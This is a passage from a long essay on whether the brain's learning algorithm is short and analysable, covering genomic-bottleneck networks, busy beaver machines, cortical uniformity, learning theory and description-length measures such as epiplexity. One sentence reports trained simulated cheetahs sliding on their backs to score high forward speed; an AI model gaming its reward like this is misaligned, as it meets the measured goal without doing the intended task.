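
J = E₀(G) + λH(G)

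low, where E₀(G) is the error rate of the untrained network built from genome G, H(G) is the amount of information in G, and λ sets how much weight to give compactness. In practice they fixed the size of the small network and minimised the error.

| Task | Weights in large network | Compression | Before training | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% |
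| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | close to trained score | – |
| Simulated running cheetah | – | 4.9-fold | close to trained score | – |

A network with random connections scores about 10 percent on either image task. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections for the digit task, performance fell to that level, so the small network had captured a pattern of wiring and not just a sensible range of connection strengths.

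The compressed networks started ahead but did not learn faster. On the photographs, their progress followed the ordinary learning curve from a later point. Whether the wiring helped with other tasks depended on the original task. Connections compressed from handwritten digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes, but those compressed from photographs helped with house numbers, where the first layers helped more in compressed form than when copied directly. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that slid along on their backs or tumbled on their heads, which earned a high score for forward speed, whereas cheetahs controlled by the compressed networks ran normally.

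These results suggest that innate skills can be encoded in little genetic information. The digit recogniser's genome has about 2,000 adjustable numbers, or 4 kilobytes at two bytes each, so about 20,000 genomes of that size would fit in 83 megabytes. This comparison understates the information that innate skills need, because the researchers supplied the overall architecture separately and building a spider's web is harder than recognising a digit.

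The experiments show that compact encodings of skills exist, but not that evolution would find them. Information flowed from the trained network back into the genome, which Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge is biologically unrealistic, since animals cannot write what they learn into their DNA. The compression was also far less than the factor of several hundred thousand that a brain would need if the genome had to determine all of its connections. The researchers argue that the method could scale, because the smallest possible genome network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Giving each of 86 billion neurons a distinct label takes only 37 binary digits per label, but wiring the neurons up to do something useful may take a much larger genome network.

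In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) later combined generated wiring with the reuse of learned circuits. They built networks for tests of short-term memory. In one test, the network receives a stream of zeros and ones and must report whether the last n digits contain an odd number of ones, for every n up to some maximum. They trained one module on the easiest version. Each time the task became harder, they added another module with the same internal connections, copied without further training.

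In earlier work, members of the group had found that copying failed for the connections between modules, so Hamidi and colleagues had a small network generate those, with three layers of 16 neurons each. For a maximum n of 40 and modules of 80 neurons, there are about 240,000 connections between modules. Training them directly takes more adjustable numbers with every added module, whereas the small network stayed nearly the same size. The generated wiring was also much more regular, and in modules of fewer than 60 neurons it withstood random disturbance better. The output connections still needed training, so the model resembles an animal that is born with useful wiring but has to finish learning, more than one born with a complete skill. Some of the small networks also took a long time to start learning, depending on their random starting values.

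### Specialised wiring

Hallquist thought that real brains contain a lot of specialised design, because damage to particular regions destroys particular abilities, and the regions are much the same from one person to the next. Patients with damage to part of the temporal lobe may be able to describe an object in detail but not recognise it. People may overlook the specialised machinery needed to recognise a hat because recognising one feels effortless. Damage to Broca's area makes it hard to produce speech, while people with damage to Wernicke's area may speak fluent nonsense without noticing.

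Neuroscientists know how the wiring works in a few cases. Some neurons that locate sounds respond only when signals from both ears reach them at the same moment. The fibres leading to them differ in length, so each neuron responds to a particular delay between the ears, and therefore to a particular direction. Other cases must involve learning. Researchers found a neuron in one patient that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, a response no genome could have specified in advance. But neurons of this kind appear only in some regions, so Hallquist inferred that those regions have complicated innate wiring suited to such learning.

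Inferring a small learning algorithm from a small genome is reasonable, but the inference could be wrong. When children suffer brain damage, other regions often take over the lost function, which suggests that brain regions are less specialised at birth than they become. Broca's area might end up handling speech in nearly everyone because of what it connects to, so a uniform learning algorithm with fixed long-distance connections could produce the same arrangement of functions in every adult. Sound localisation is harder to explain this way because it depends on the physical layout of the nerve fibres.

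Hallquist could be right about every region without violating the genome bound. If the brain's share were the illustrative 28 megabytes, each of the 104 cortical areas would get about 270 kilobytes, or 27 times the length of Karpathy's script. That could encode a separate learning algorithm for each area, with room left for exceptions.

Hallquist explained his objection about clever reuse by imagining programmers trying to make a much smaller version of Windows. They would reuse code wherever they could, but their tricks would be specific to that system and wouldn't show anyone how to build a more powerful one. A reader replied with the example of a real project that aimed to fit an operating system, office software and compilers into about 20,000 lines. Its graphics code draws everything from letters to whole windows in the same way, so rotating a window takes only two extra lines. In that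 case reuse made the system more general. But those programmers were trying to write code that people could understand, and natural selection doesn't select for that.

The claim that survives all this is roughly the one Yudkowsky (1999) made on a mailing list, in *Re: Human minds on Windows(?)*, twelve years before Jane Street. Another member had guessed that an elegant program for the processes of the mind might run to ten trillion lines. Yudkowsky answered that it shouldn't need more information than human DNA, "750M, tops". That still looks right after allowing for the cell's chemistry and for surroundings that an engineer can also supply, and it makes ten trillion lines far too many. But 83 megabytes of code at fifty characters a line is about 1.7 million lines, or 33,000 printed pages, while Karpathy's script takes up four pages. We can't tell from the size of the genome which of these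 the brain's learning algorithm more closely resembles.

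## Is a short learning algorithm one that people can analyse?

If the brain's learning algorithm were closer to four pages long than to 33,000, anyone could read it in an afternoon. It might still be hard to find, though, and the hope for a clean theory depends on people working out what it does, which they might not be able to do.

Being short, being easy to find and being easy to analyse are separate properties. A program with a million lines that each print one word is long but easy to analyse. A short program can be very hard to find, since there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible files the length of Karpathy's ten-kilobyte script. And people often find programs they can't analyse. Engineers developed language models largely by trial and error, and natural selection produced the brain with no analysis at all.

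### Programs of a few bytes

The clearest examples of short programs that resist analysis are Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers. Each has an endless tape of zeros and ones, a head that reads one square at a time, and a small number of states. For each state and symbol, a fixed table gives what the head writes, which way it moves and which state the machine enters next. Some machines eventually halt, and others run forever.

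In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó turned this into what he called the busy beaver game, as Quanta Magazine (2025) recounts. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts. Anyone who knew BB(n) could find out whether a given n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for that many steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop. But Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can settle this question for every machine, so no algorithm can compute BB(n) for every n.

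BB(2), BB(3) and BB(4) are 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that BB(5) is 47,176,870, using software that checks each step of the proof. In 1989, Marxen and Buntrock had found the machine that runs for this long, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. It took until 2024 to prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting.

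BB(6) is still unknown. A six-state machine has about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ possible tables, so 58 bits are enough to specify one. At the end of October 2026, researchers still could not classify 608 six-state machines, counting equivalent machines once.

One of these is Antihydra. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reduces its behaviour to a rule about two numbers, h and c, which start at 8 and 0. Each step adds 2 to c if h is even or subtracts 1 from c if h is odd, then increases h by half its value, rounded down. The machine halts if c ever reaches −1. The first values of h are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and 60, which take c to 2, 4, 6, 5, 7 and 9.

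Nobody has proved whether Antihydra halts, but it almost certainly doesn't. If odd and even values of h came up like fair coin flips, the probability P(c) of ever falling from c to −1 would satisfy

P(c) = ½P(c + 2) + ½P(c − 1)

and the solution that fits the game is

P(c) = ((√5 − 1)/2)^(c + 1) ≈ 0.618^(c + 1)

Programmers have simulated the rule for 2³⁸ steps, and by then c was above 2³⁷. If h were odd or even at random, like a coin flip, the chance of c ever falling to −1 after that would be less than one in a number with 28 billion digits. Busy beaver researchers describe machines like this as "probviously" non-halting. But h isn't random, and proving that its odd and even values behave enough like coin flips seems to require progress on a long-standing problem about powers of 3/2.

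People can even understand exactly how a machine works without knowing whether it will ever halt. In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) built a system around Google's Gemini model that proposes a compact arithmetic rule for a machine based on its run, then proves the rule correct. It did this for eleven six-state machines that had no published analysis. Each rule describes every step its machine will ever take, but whether the machine halts is still an open question. As Dos Santos and colleagues note, the mathematician John Conway showed in 1972 that no algorithm can answer questions like this for all rules of a similar kind.

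The usual axioms of mathematics, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), may not be enough to settle whether a slightly larger machine halts. A machine can work through every possible proof in ZF and halt if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, this machine runs forever, but ZF can't prove that it does, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

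BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives the size of the smallest known Turing machine for which ZF cannot settle whether it halts. The record was 7,910 states in 2016, 432 in August 2025 and 215 on October 21, 2026. A table for 215 states takes about 524 bytes, a twentieth of the length of Karpathy's script. Scott Aaronson conjectures that 20 states or fewer are enough, and a table for 20 states would take about 32 bytes.

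Even when a proof exists, it can be far longer than the program. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* lists a 95-state machine, published by Google DeepMind in October 2026, that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. The machine's table takes about 200 bytes. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the hypothesis, so we now know that the machine never halts. The proof takes up 17 million lines of computer-checked code, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Working without AI, Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft of a different proof, so much shorter arguments may be possible. But no computable formula can limit the length of such proofs based on the length of the program.

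So a short description doesn't guarantee that people can analyse something. But these examples probably exaggerate how hard a learning algorithm is to analyse. Busy beaver researchers look for the hardest cases, and automatic methods have dealt with nearly all six-state machines. Whether a machine halts also depends on its entire infinite future, while a person training an AI could be satisfied with a guarantee for the next ten years. And natural selection would not have kept a learning algorithm that behaved erratically. Nearly every child learns to talk, so people can predict at least some of what the brain's algorithm does without a theory of it.

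### A worm with a published wiring diagram

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a test of how much people can learn from a short description. Biologists published a nearly complete version of its 7-kilobyte wiring list in 1986, and it has helped them make some predictions. For instance, they know which neurons make the worm back away from a touch near its head, and the worm stops responding if they kill those neurons with a laser. Researchers can also estimate how fast a worm is crawling and how it is bending from recordings of its neurons.

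The wiring diagram alone predicts much less. In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from those expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with.

This is weaker evidence against short descriptions than it might seem, because the 7-kilobyte list leaves out the strength of each connection and even whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. A full description would be longer, and it might make the worm's behaviour easier to predict. But the worm shows that a description can look complete and still omit something important, which should worry anyone hoping to work out the brain's learning algorithm from its anatomy.

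### Is the brain's learner orderly?

Whether people can analyse a learning algorithm may depend less on its length than on its regularity. Since the genome can't list a large brain's connections, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* argues that the genome specifies modules instead, and that the embryo grows each module by repeating a simple pattern. The main visual area of the human cortex has about 200 million neurons, but its design could be as short as that of a much smaller region.

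Byrnes proposes, more specifically, that most parts of the brain learn from scratch, meaning that their outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. He thinks this is true of the cortex and the striatum beneath it, which together make up about 80 percent of the brain's volume, and of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which adds another 10 percent or so. The brainstem and hypothalamus are the main exceptions. They work from birth, and Byrnes attributes newborn animals' useful behaviour to them. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes them run away.

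Learning from scratch doesn't imply that the learning algorithm is simple. Byrnes points out that the cortex could run 50,000 completely different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still fit his definition. The case for simplicity also depends on cortical uniformity, the claim that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. Byrnes believes that a researcher who fully understood one area would be well on the way to understanding all the others.

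One of his arguments is that the three-layer and six-layer parts of the cortex look more like different settings of one algorithm than like two different algorithms, because there are intermediate forms between them. Most of the cortex has six layers of cells, and some older parts have three. It is hard to imagine a gradual series of useful programs leading from one that sorts lists to one that solves logic puzzles, but engineers can gradually change the size of the parts in a neural network and it will still learn at every stage.

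Uniformity also fits what happens when cortex receives unusual input. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, describes an experiment in which Mriganka Sur's team redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That area developed a map of neurons tuned to different orientations, much like the one in ordinary visual cortex, and the ferrets learned to respond differently to lights in different places. Nielsen calls the result astonishing but considers it limited evidence, since the map was messier than usual and the tests measured only crude vision. Blind people who navigate by listening to the echoes of clicks also seem to use their visual cortex for this.

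Byrnes's last argument concerns randomness. In the cerebellum and some other places, huge numbers of tiny neurons called granule cells each combine a few nearby signals, and he thinks the choice of signals is random at a small scale. This gives the next neurons a great variety of combinations to draw on, but they have to learn which ones are useful, because the genome can't specify in advance what to do with a combination that arises by chance. If he is right, natural selection could not have preset the connections from granule cells to the next neurons, however helpful that would have been.

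Readers with a background in neuroscience raised several objections. One pointed out that neurons in the visual cortex respond to particular orientations even in animals whose eyelids have been shut since before they could see. Byrnes asked whether this still holds without retinal waves, bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before an animal can see. He suspects the waves act as practice data for the cortex. The commenter replied that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex substantially. Mice with abnormal waves have trouble following moving stripes, and their visual neurons respond abnormally.

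This exchange supports Byrnes, because it suggests that the cortex learns its early tuning from input. But if the genome supplies practice data, anyone who wants to copy or analyse the learner has to understand that data as well as the learning rule.

The same commenter argued that the cortex is not really uniform, since its regions differ in which layers they have and how thick those layers are. Byrnes regards these differences as settings of one algorithm. The commenter also doubted that an animal has time to learn everything from scratch, and gave the example of convolutional networks, which learned to recognise images well because engineers built in the assumption that nearby pixels belong together. Byrnes answered that a convolutional network does learn from scratch, because it starts with random weights and the built-in assumption only makes some patterns easier to learn than others.

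In the end they mostly agreed that a program that learns from scratch could do what the cortex does. But the commenter expected the program's learning rule and architecture to contain a lot of detail from the genome, and this disagreement matters more for a clean theory. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky went further than the commenter. He thought intelligence comes from a vast diversity of mechanisms and that no single principle explains it. Nielsen isn't persuaded, because different brain regions could follow from common principles, just as gravity explains the motions of both comets and planets.

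Nielsen's own estimate leaves room for a lot of detail. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million bases, or 250 million bits. If half of those bits concern the brain, that half is equivalent to about 25 million English words, or 30 copies of the King James Bible. Nielsen thinks a group of specialists could understand this much together. He leans towards a simple algorithm, mainly because optimism is good for research, but he doubts anyone will match human intelligence with a program of a thousand lines or fewer. The short training code of language models has made that prediction look less safe.

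If the cortex is uniform, there is much less to read. Under the illustrative figures used earlier, each of its 104 areas had its own 270 kilobytes, most of which would be unnecessary if the areas shared one algorithm. This would be real progress towards describing the learner, but an orderly rule can still be hard to analyse. Antihydra's rule is orderly too, and no one has proved whether it halts.

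### What theory predicts about training

Artificial networks are a better test of whether people can analyse a short learner, because researchers have the complete code, can inspect every weight at every training step, and can repeat the training as often as their computing budget allows. The resulting theory is useful for some questions but offers almost nothing on others.

One success concerns the learning rate, which controls how much each weight changes at each step. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, training wastes time. The best value used to shift as networks grew, so engineers had to search for it again at great expense. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to avoid this. In a layer of width n, each neuron adds up n inputs. With the usual training method, each of its weights moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step, and these movements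 tend to push the sum in the same direction. The total change is therefore proportional to

n × η

and keeping it constant as the layer gets wider requires η to shrink in proportion to 1/n. Together with similar rules for other layers and for the initial weights, this allows engineers to find good settings on a small network and use them on a large one. In 2022, Yang and colleagues tuned a network with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. It did better than OpenAI's published results for a GPT-3 model of that size.

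Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with which solutions a network prefers. Many different settings of the weights produce exactly the same behaviour, so counting weights is a poor way to measure how complex a solution is. Watanabe replaced the count with a number λ, the learning coefficient, which is lower when more of the nearby settings work almost equally well. After n training examples, an idealised learner favours the solution with the lowest value of

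nL + λ log n

where L is the average error per example. Suppose one solution is simple and another is more accurate, with an error lower by 0.01 but a λ that is higher by 50. The learner will prefer the simple one until 0.01n is greater than 50 log n, which happens at about 55,000 examples. It then switches to the more accurate one. The theory therefore explains how a network could change its behaviour abruptly even though its data changes gradually.

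However, the formula applies to a learner that weighs all possible settings at once, whereas real training follows a single path through them. To predict a switch with it, researchers also need L and λ for both solutions, which they usually estimate from networks they have already trained. The formula doesn't identify the solutions in advance or show whether two equally accurate ones pursue different goals.

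Researchers still disagree about why training works as well as it does. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) compare the state of the field to the study of electricity between Volta's battery of 1800 and Maxwell's theory of 1864, when people could build useful devices without a theory of them. They propose two principles. The first, sparse compositionality, is that the functions worth learning are built from small parts, each with only a few inputs. They argue that this holds for anything a computer can calculate efficiently, and that it explains why networks with many layers are suited to learning. The second, genericity, is that real-world problems give a learner early hints about which way to adjust its weights. They acknowledge that this second principle is more of a conjecture.

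The argument depends heavily on the conjecture, because compositional structure alone is not enough to make something learnable. Modern ciphers consist of small parts and are efficient to compute, but they are designed so that nobody can learn them from examples. Even if both principles are correct, they explain why a network can learn to predict its data, not which concepts or goals it will end up with. There are theorems about the goals of idealised agents, but they don't start from this kind of training code. To find out what a particular network has learned, researchers have to test it or look inside it.

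A learning algorithm's shortness is therefore only weak evidence that people can analyse it. Nobody is likely to find a compact theory of 33,000 pages of unrelated mechanisms, so learning that the brain's algorithm takes four pages would make a theory more plausible. But language models already have short learning algorithms, and their goals are still hard to predict. Yang's rule for learning rates works because a wide layer adds up so many small effects that their total is predictable, not because the code is short. The pressure of a gas is predictable for the same reason, even though the paths of its molecules are not. Engineers can use averages like these to predict whether training will be stable, but there is no reason to assume that a network's goals are averages of this kind.

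## How can a short learner produce a model far more complex than itself?

Even if people could fully analyse a learner, they would still have to deal with the model it produces, which can be much bigger. Karpathy's script is ten kilobytes, while GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes. Most of the information in those weights comes from the training data, and a simple inequality limits how much they can hold.

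### Adding up the sources

Suppose a learner A trains on data D, makes some random choices R along the way, and ends up as a learned model M. One way to describe M is to write down the shortest program for A, the shortest description of D and a list of the random choices, and then add an instruction to run A on D with those choices. The shortest description of M can't be longer than this one, so

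K(M) ≤ K(A) + K(D) + |R| + c

where |R| is the number of bits in the list of random choices and c is the length of the added instruction, which is the same for every learner and dataset.

K(A) is the description length of the learner. For a brain, this is the term that the genome bound is about.

K(D) covers everything the learner takes in, and it is often enormous. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion weights, or 32 gigabytes, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. If the learner is ten kilobytes, the inequality allows this model to be hundreds of millions of times as complex as its learner, though the size of the model's file sets a tighter limit.

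When data are scarce, a short learner does limit the model's complexity. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Requential Coding* that a network with billions of weights trained on just a few examples must have a short description, however large its file is.

The random choices include a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Software usually generates them from a seed, a single starting number, so listing the seed is enough and |R| is a few bytes. A brain has no seed. Chance affects how its cells grow and when they fire, so an exact description of one particular brain would have to record all these chance effects. They add to the description length just as knowledge does, although most of them probably make no difference to what the person knows.

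The inequality also gives only an upper limit on the model's complexity, since a learner that ignores its data will produce a simple model from any amount of text. Proving a lower limit is much harder, because of a theorem by Gregory Chaitin. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that any system of axioms has some number L such that nobody can use the axioms to prove that a particular string has a description length above L. L is often no more than a few thousand bits. So nobody can prove from the usual axioms that GPT-3's weights take more than about a kilobyte to describe, even though they almost certainly do.

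However clever a learner is, it can add at most about its own length in information. *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function* (Thomas English, 2000) showed this for programs that look up the values of a function one at a time, in any order, and try to guess each value before seeing it. The list of values in the order the program read them can differ in complexity from the original list by at most about the length of the program. If the original were much more complex than the new list, someone could recover it by running the program on every possible function until one produced the new list. The program and the new list would then give a short description of the original, which by assumption has none.

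A short program can guess the values of a patternless function only by luck. Almost all functions are patternless, since fewer than one in 2ᵏ can be compressed by more than k bits. Short learners do well in practice because the data people give them are full of patterns. On this view, the knowledge comes from the data, and the learner adds a few kilobytes at most.

### Tens of millions of weights from the rules of chess

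AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, doesn't seem to fit this picture. It learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far better than any person. The rules of chess take up a few hundred bytes and the learning algorithm is a short program, yet the trained network has tens of millions of weights. Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero as their main puzzle because it isn't obvious where all the information in those weights came from.

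According to the inequality, there was hardly any. The games that AlphaZero played don't count as data from outside, because the program produced them itself. Apart from the rules, K(D) is zero. If the random numbers come from a seed, the whole network has a description of a few kilobytes, which amounts to "run this program and see what you get". (A real training run uses many chips whose exact timing nobody records, so the particular weights DeepMind ended up with may have a longer description. But a run on one slow, predictable machine should give a network about as strong.)

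Perfect chess has an even shorter description. A program can examine every possible continuation, assume that both sides choose their best moves, and work backwards. The program needs only a few lines of code, but it would take far too long to run. AlphaZero's network plays less than perfectly, but it can evaluate a position in a fraction of a second.

The few-kilobyte description is correct but almost useless, because anyone who has it must still run thousands of hours of computation on Google's AI chips before they can play a move. Someone who has the weights can start playing immediately. Finzi and colleagues argue that a theory in which AlphaZero learns almost nothing measures the wrong thing, because it wrongly assumes an observer with unlimited time.

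### Measures that count time

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed one remedy in 1988. The logical depth of an object is the time it takes to produce the object from a nearly shortest description:

depth_s(x) = min { time(p) : L(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }

As before, p is a program in the language L that produces x. The number s is a small allowance that keeps a difference of a few bits in program length from changing the answer. A million zeros and a million coin flips are both shallow, because their shortest programs finish quickly. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep, since producing them from their short description takes an enormous amount of computing, but nobody can rule out a program for them that is both short and fast.

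Time-bounded complexity fixes the time instead and asks for the length:

K^t(x) = min { |p| : L(p) = x within t steps }

The length of the shortest description that can produce AlphaZero's weights within time t depends heavily on t. If t is long enough for a training run, a few kilobytes are enough. If t is one second, the shortest known description is roughly the weights file itself, which is thousands of times longer.

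In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) applies the same idea to language models. He argues that a model's weights are "nonuniform advice", which is information that a program receives ready-made because it can't easily work it out for itself. Training can take months, while answering a question takes seconds or minutes, so nobody could repeat the training for every question. The weights also preserve a blurred copy of the training data, and they change how the model computes, since better-trained models reason better with the same code. The learning process is "uniform", meaning that one short algorithm works in every case, so in Fortnow's terms a uniform learner produces a nonuniform model.

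Time-bounded complexity still has a serious flaw as a measure of what there is to learn. A good cryptographic pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. The generator and seed give a short, fast description of the string, but someone who doesn't know the seed can learn nothing from the string except that it looks random. A measure of what a learner could get out of data must separate patterns from noise as they appear to an observer with limited time.

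Finzi and colleagues do this with a quantity they call epiplexity. Suppose X is a dataset and P is a program that assigns a probability to every dataset that might have occurred. Using P, a file compressor can store X in log₂(1/P(X)) bits. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimises the total

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

where E stands for the average over the datasets that the source might produce. The total is the cost of writing down the program plus the cost of writing down whatever the program fails to predict. Epiplexity is the first part, |P*|, and time-bounded entropy is the second. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the program "every outcome is equally likely" is very short and nothing does better. A string of zeros has little of either. Finzi and colleagues proved that the output of a pseudorandom generator behaves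 like coin flips for any observer who has a reasonable but limited amount of time.

### Simple rules that take a lot of learning

Nobody can compute epiplexity exactly, because that would require searching through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimated it with neural networks. Roughly, they added up how much a network's predictions improved during training. The total is small if the predictions never improve, because the network has learned nothing, or if they become perfect at once, because there was little to learn. A long, steady improvement means that the network is learning a lot of structure.

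One test of this used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change in steps. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one. The networks took a row of 64 cells as input and had to predict its state 48 steps later.

The networks learned rule 15's repeating pattern almost immediately but made no progress on rule 30, whose output appears chaotic. With rule 54 they kept improving as training went on, and the estimated epiplexity was high. Although the three rules are equally long and run equally fast, the amount there was to learn from them differed enormously.

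In a second experiment with rule 54, what the networks learned also depended on their computing power. A network with little computing power couldn't apply the rule 64 times in a row, so it had to predict the final row directly, apparently by learning to recognise patterns that drift along the row and what happens when they collide. With more computing power, these networks learned more. Past a certain point, a network that wrote out some of the rows in between did better, and the estimated length of the best program suddenly dropped, probably because the network had found the simple rule. A learner without enough computing power to run the short solution has to learn a longer one. AlphaZero's network is similarly a longer substitute for the short program that could play perfect chess with enough computing power.

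A learned model can even contain methods that weren't in the process that generated its data. A mystery writer picks the culprit first and then plants the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the culprit has to work it out from the evidence. Finzi and colleagues tested a simple version of this. They generated sequences of eight symbols, with fixed probabilities for which symbol follows which, and hid some of these probabilities from the network. The network learned to use the ones it was given and to infer the rest from the sequence, although the program that generated the sequences never inferred anything. The network learned the most when some of the probabilities were hidden but not all, because it then needed both methods.

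The order of the data also affects how much structure a network learns. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks on chess records that gave the moves before the final position, and others on records that gave the final position first. Both versions contain the same information, but working out the moves from the final position is harder, and networks trained that way learned more structure. After further training on new tasks, they matched the other networks on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

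These estimates come from fairly small networks, and the theory behind them proves much less than the experiments suggest. The paper's best theorem shows that some data sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data, which guarantees very little structure even for huge datasets. The theorem also assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

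Still, AlphaZero is enough to show that description length is the wrong measure of how hard a model is to steer. If someone had changed one sign in its training code so that it earned points for losing, the description of the resulting network would be at most a few bits longer or shorter, but nearly every weight would be different and the network would play to lose. Knowing that both networks have short descriptions wouldn't help someone tell which one they had been given, unless they could rerun the training.

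A model with a long description isn't necessarily hard to steer, either. A telephone directory, for example, contains a lot of information, and anyone can correct an entry. Epiplexity is a better measure of how much there is to understand in a model, but Finzi and colleagues warn that it doesn't distinguish structure that matters for a given purpose from structure that doesn't.

### How much does a person learn?

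Researchers' estimates of how much people actually learn range from about a megabyte to tens of terabytes.

The lowest figure is for language alone. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) added up what an English speaker has to know about speech sounds, grammar, and the forms, meanings and frequencies of words. The total was 12.5 million bits, most of it for word meanings. Grammar accounted for very little, even in their highest estimate. To reach the total by age 18, a person would have to learn nearly 2,000 bits a day.

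In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much an adult remembers. He calculated a rate of learning from experiments on how much people retain from texts and pictures, then extended it over a lifetime, allowing for forgetting. The result was about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

A third estimate starts from behaviour. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed tasks that involve perception, movement and memory, and found that people handle information at about 10 bits per second in nearly all of them. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, this counts only differences that affect the outcome of the task. Which key a typist presses counts, but how hard they press it doesn't. Over 80 years, or 2.5 billion seconds, it comes to

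10 × 2.5 × 10⁹ = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits ≈ 3 gigabytes

This would be the total if people never slept or forgot anything. It might still be too low, because the brain could learn from things that never affect what a person does in a task, such as the fine detail of what they see.

Counting neurons gives a similar figure under one theory of how they store knowledge. *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* cites a calculation on this basis that puts the brain's raw storage at 1 to 10 gigabytes. As a check, it compares this with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which fits on two CDs. The reasoning is that people know only a small part of its contents but make up for it with everyday knowledge that it leaves out.

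The highest estimates come from synapses. In 2015 Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues reconstructed a tiny piece of rat brain and found that its synapses came in about 26 distinguishable sizes, which are a good indication of their strength. Telling 26 sizes apart takes log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits. If human synapses are similar, then

10¹⁴ × 4.7 bits = 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits ≈ 59 terabytes

There may be more synapses than this. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) gives the textbook range as 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, and the top of that range would raise the estimate to 590 terabytes.

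| Estimate | Size | Compared with the raw genome (775 MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Mollica and Piantadosi, language only | 1.5 MB | 1/500 |
| Landauer, lifetime memory | 125 MB | 1/6 |
| Zheng and Meister's rate over 80 years | 3 GB | 4 times |
| Storage based on neurons | 1–10 GB | 1–13 times |
| Synapses at 4.7 bits each | 59 TB | 76,000 times |

These estimates differ by a factor of 40 million partly because they measure different things. Landauer's estimate measures what people can show they remember. Tests of memory for texts and pictures are likely to miss a lot, such as how to keep one's balance or recognise a friend from their walk. The synapse figure is a capacity, like the size of a hard disk, and would be the same for someone who had learned nothing. Some of the differences in strength between synapses must be due to chance, and the brain may store the same thing in many synapses so that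 losing a few does no harm.

Estimates based on what people remember don't show that a person learns vastly more than they inherit, though people who use the genome argument often assume this. Landauer's estimate of 125 megabytes is smaller than the raw genome and only one and a half times the 83 megabytes that natural selection preserves. The learner alone may need only a few megabytes, which makes the gap larger, but still far smaller than the gap between Karpathy's script and GPT-3. The conclusion that learned content is thousands of times larger than the genome relies on the capacity of synapses and assumes that people use a good part of it.

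### How much does a language model learn?

Researchers can measure the capacity of language models directly. Morris and colleagues trained networks on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so the networks could improve only by memorising. Each sequence had 64 symbols drawn from a set of 2,048, which makes 704 bits. After training, they calculated how many bits a compressor saved on the sequences by using the network's predictions. This saving is the amount the network had memorised.

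Networks memorised small datasets of random sequences completely. With larger datasets, the total amount they memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight for networks with between 100,000 and 20 million weights. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra bits stored none of the data. Since random sequences almost never have a description shorter than themselves, this measurement is about as close as anyone can get to a lower limit on a network's description length.

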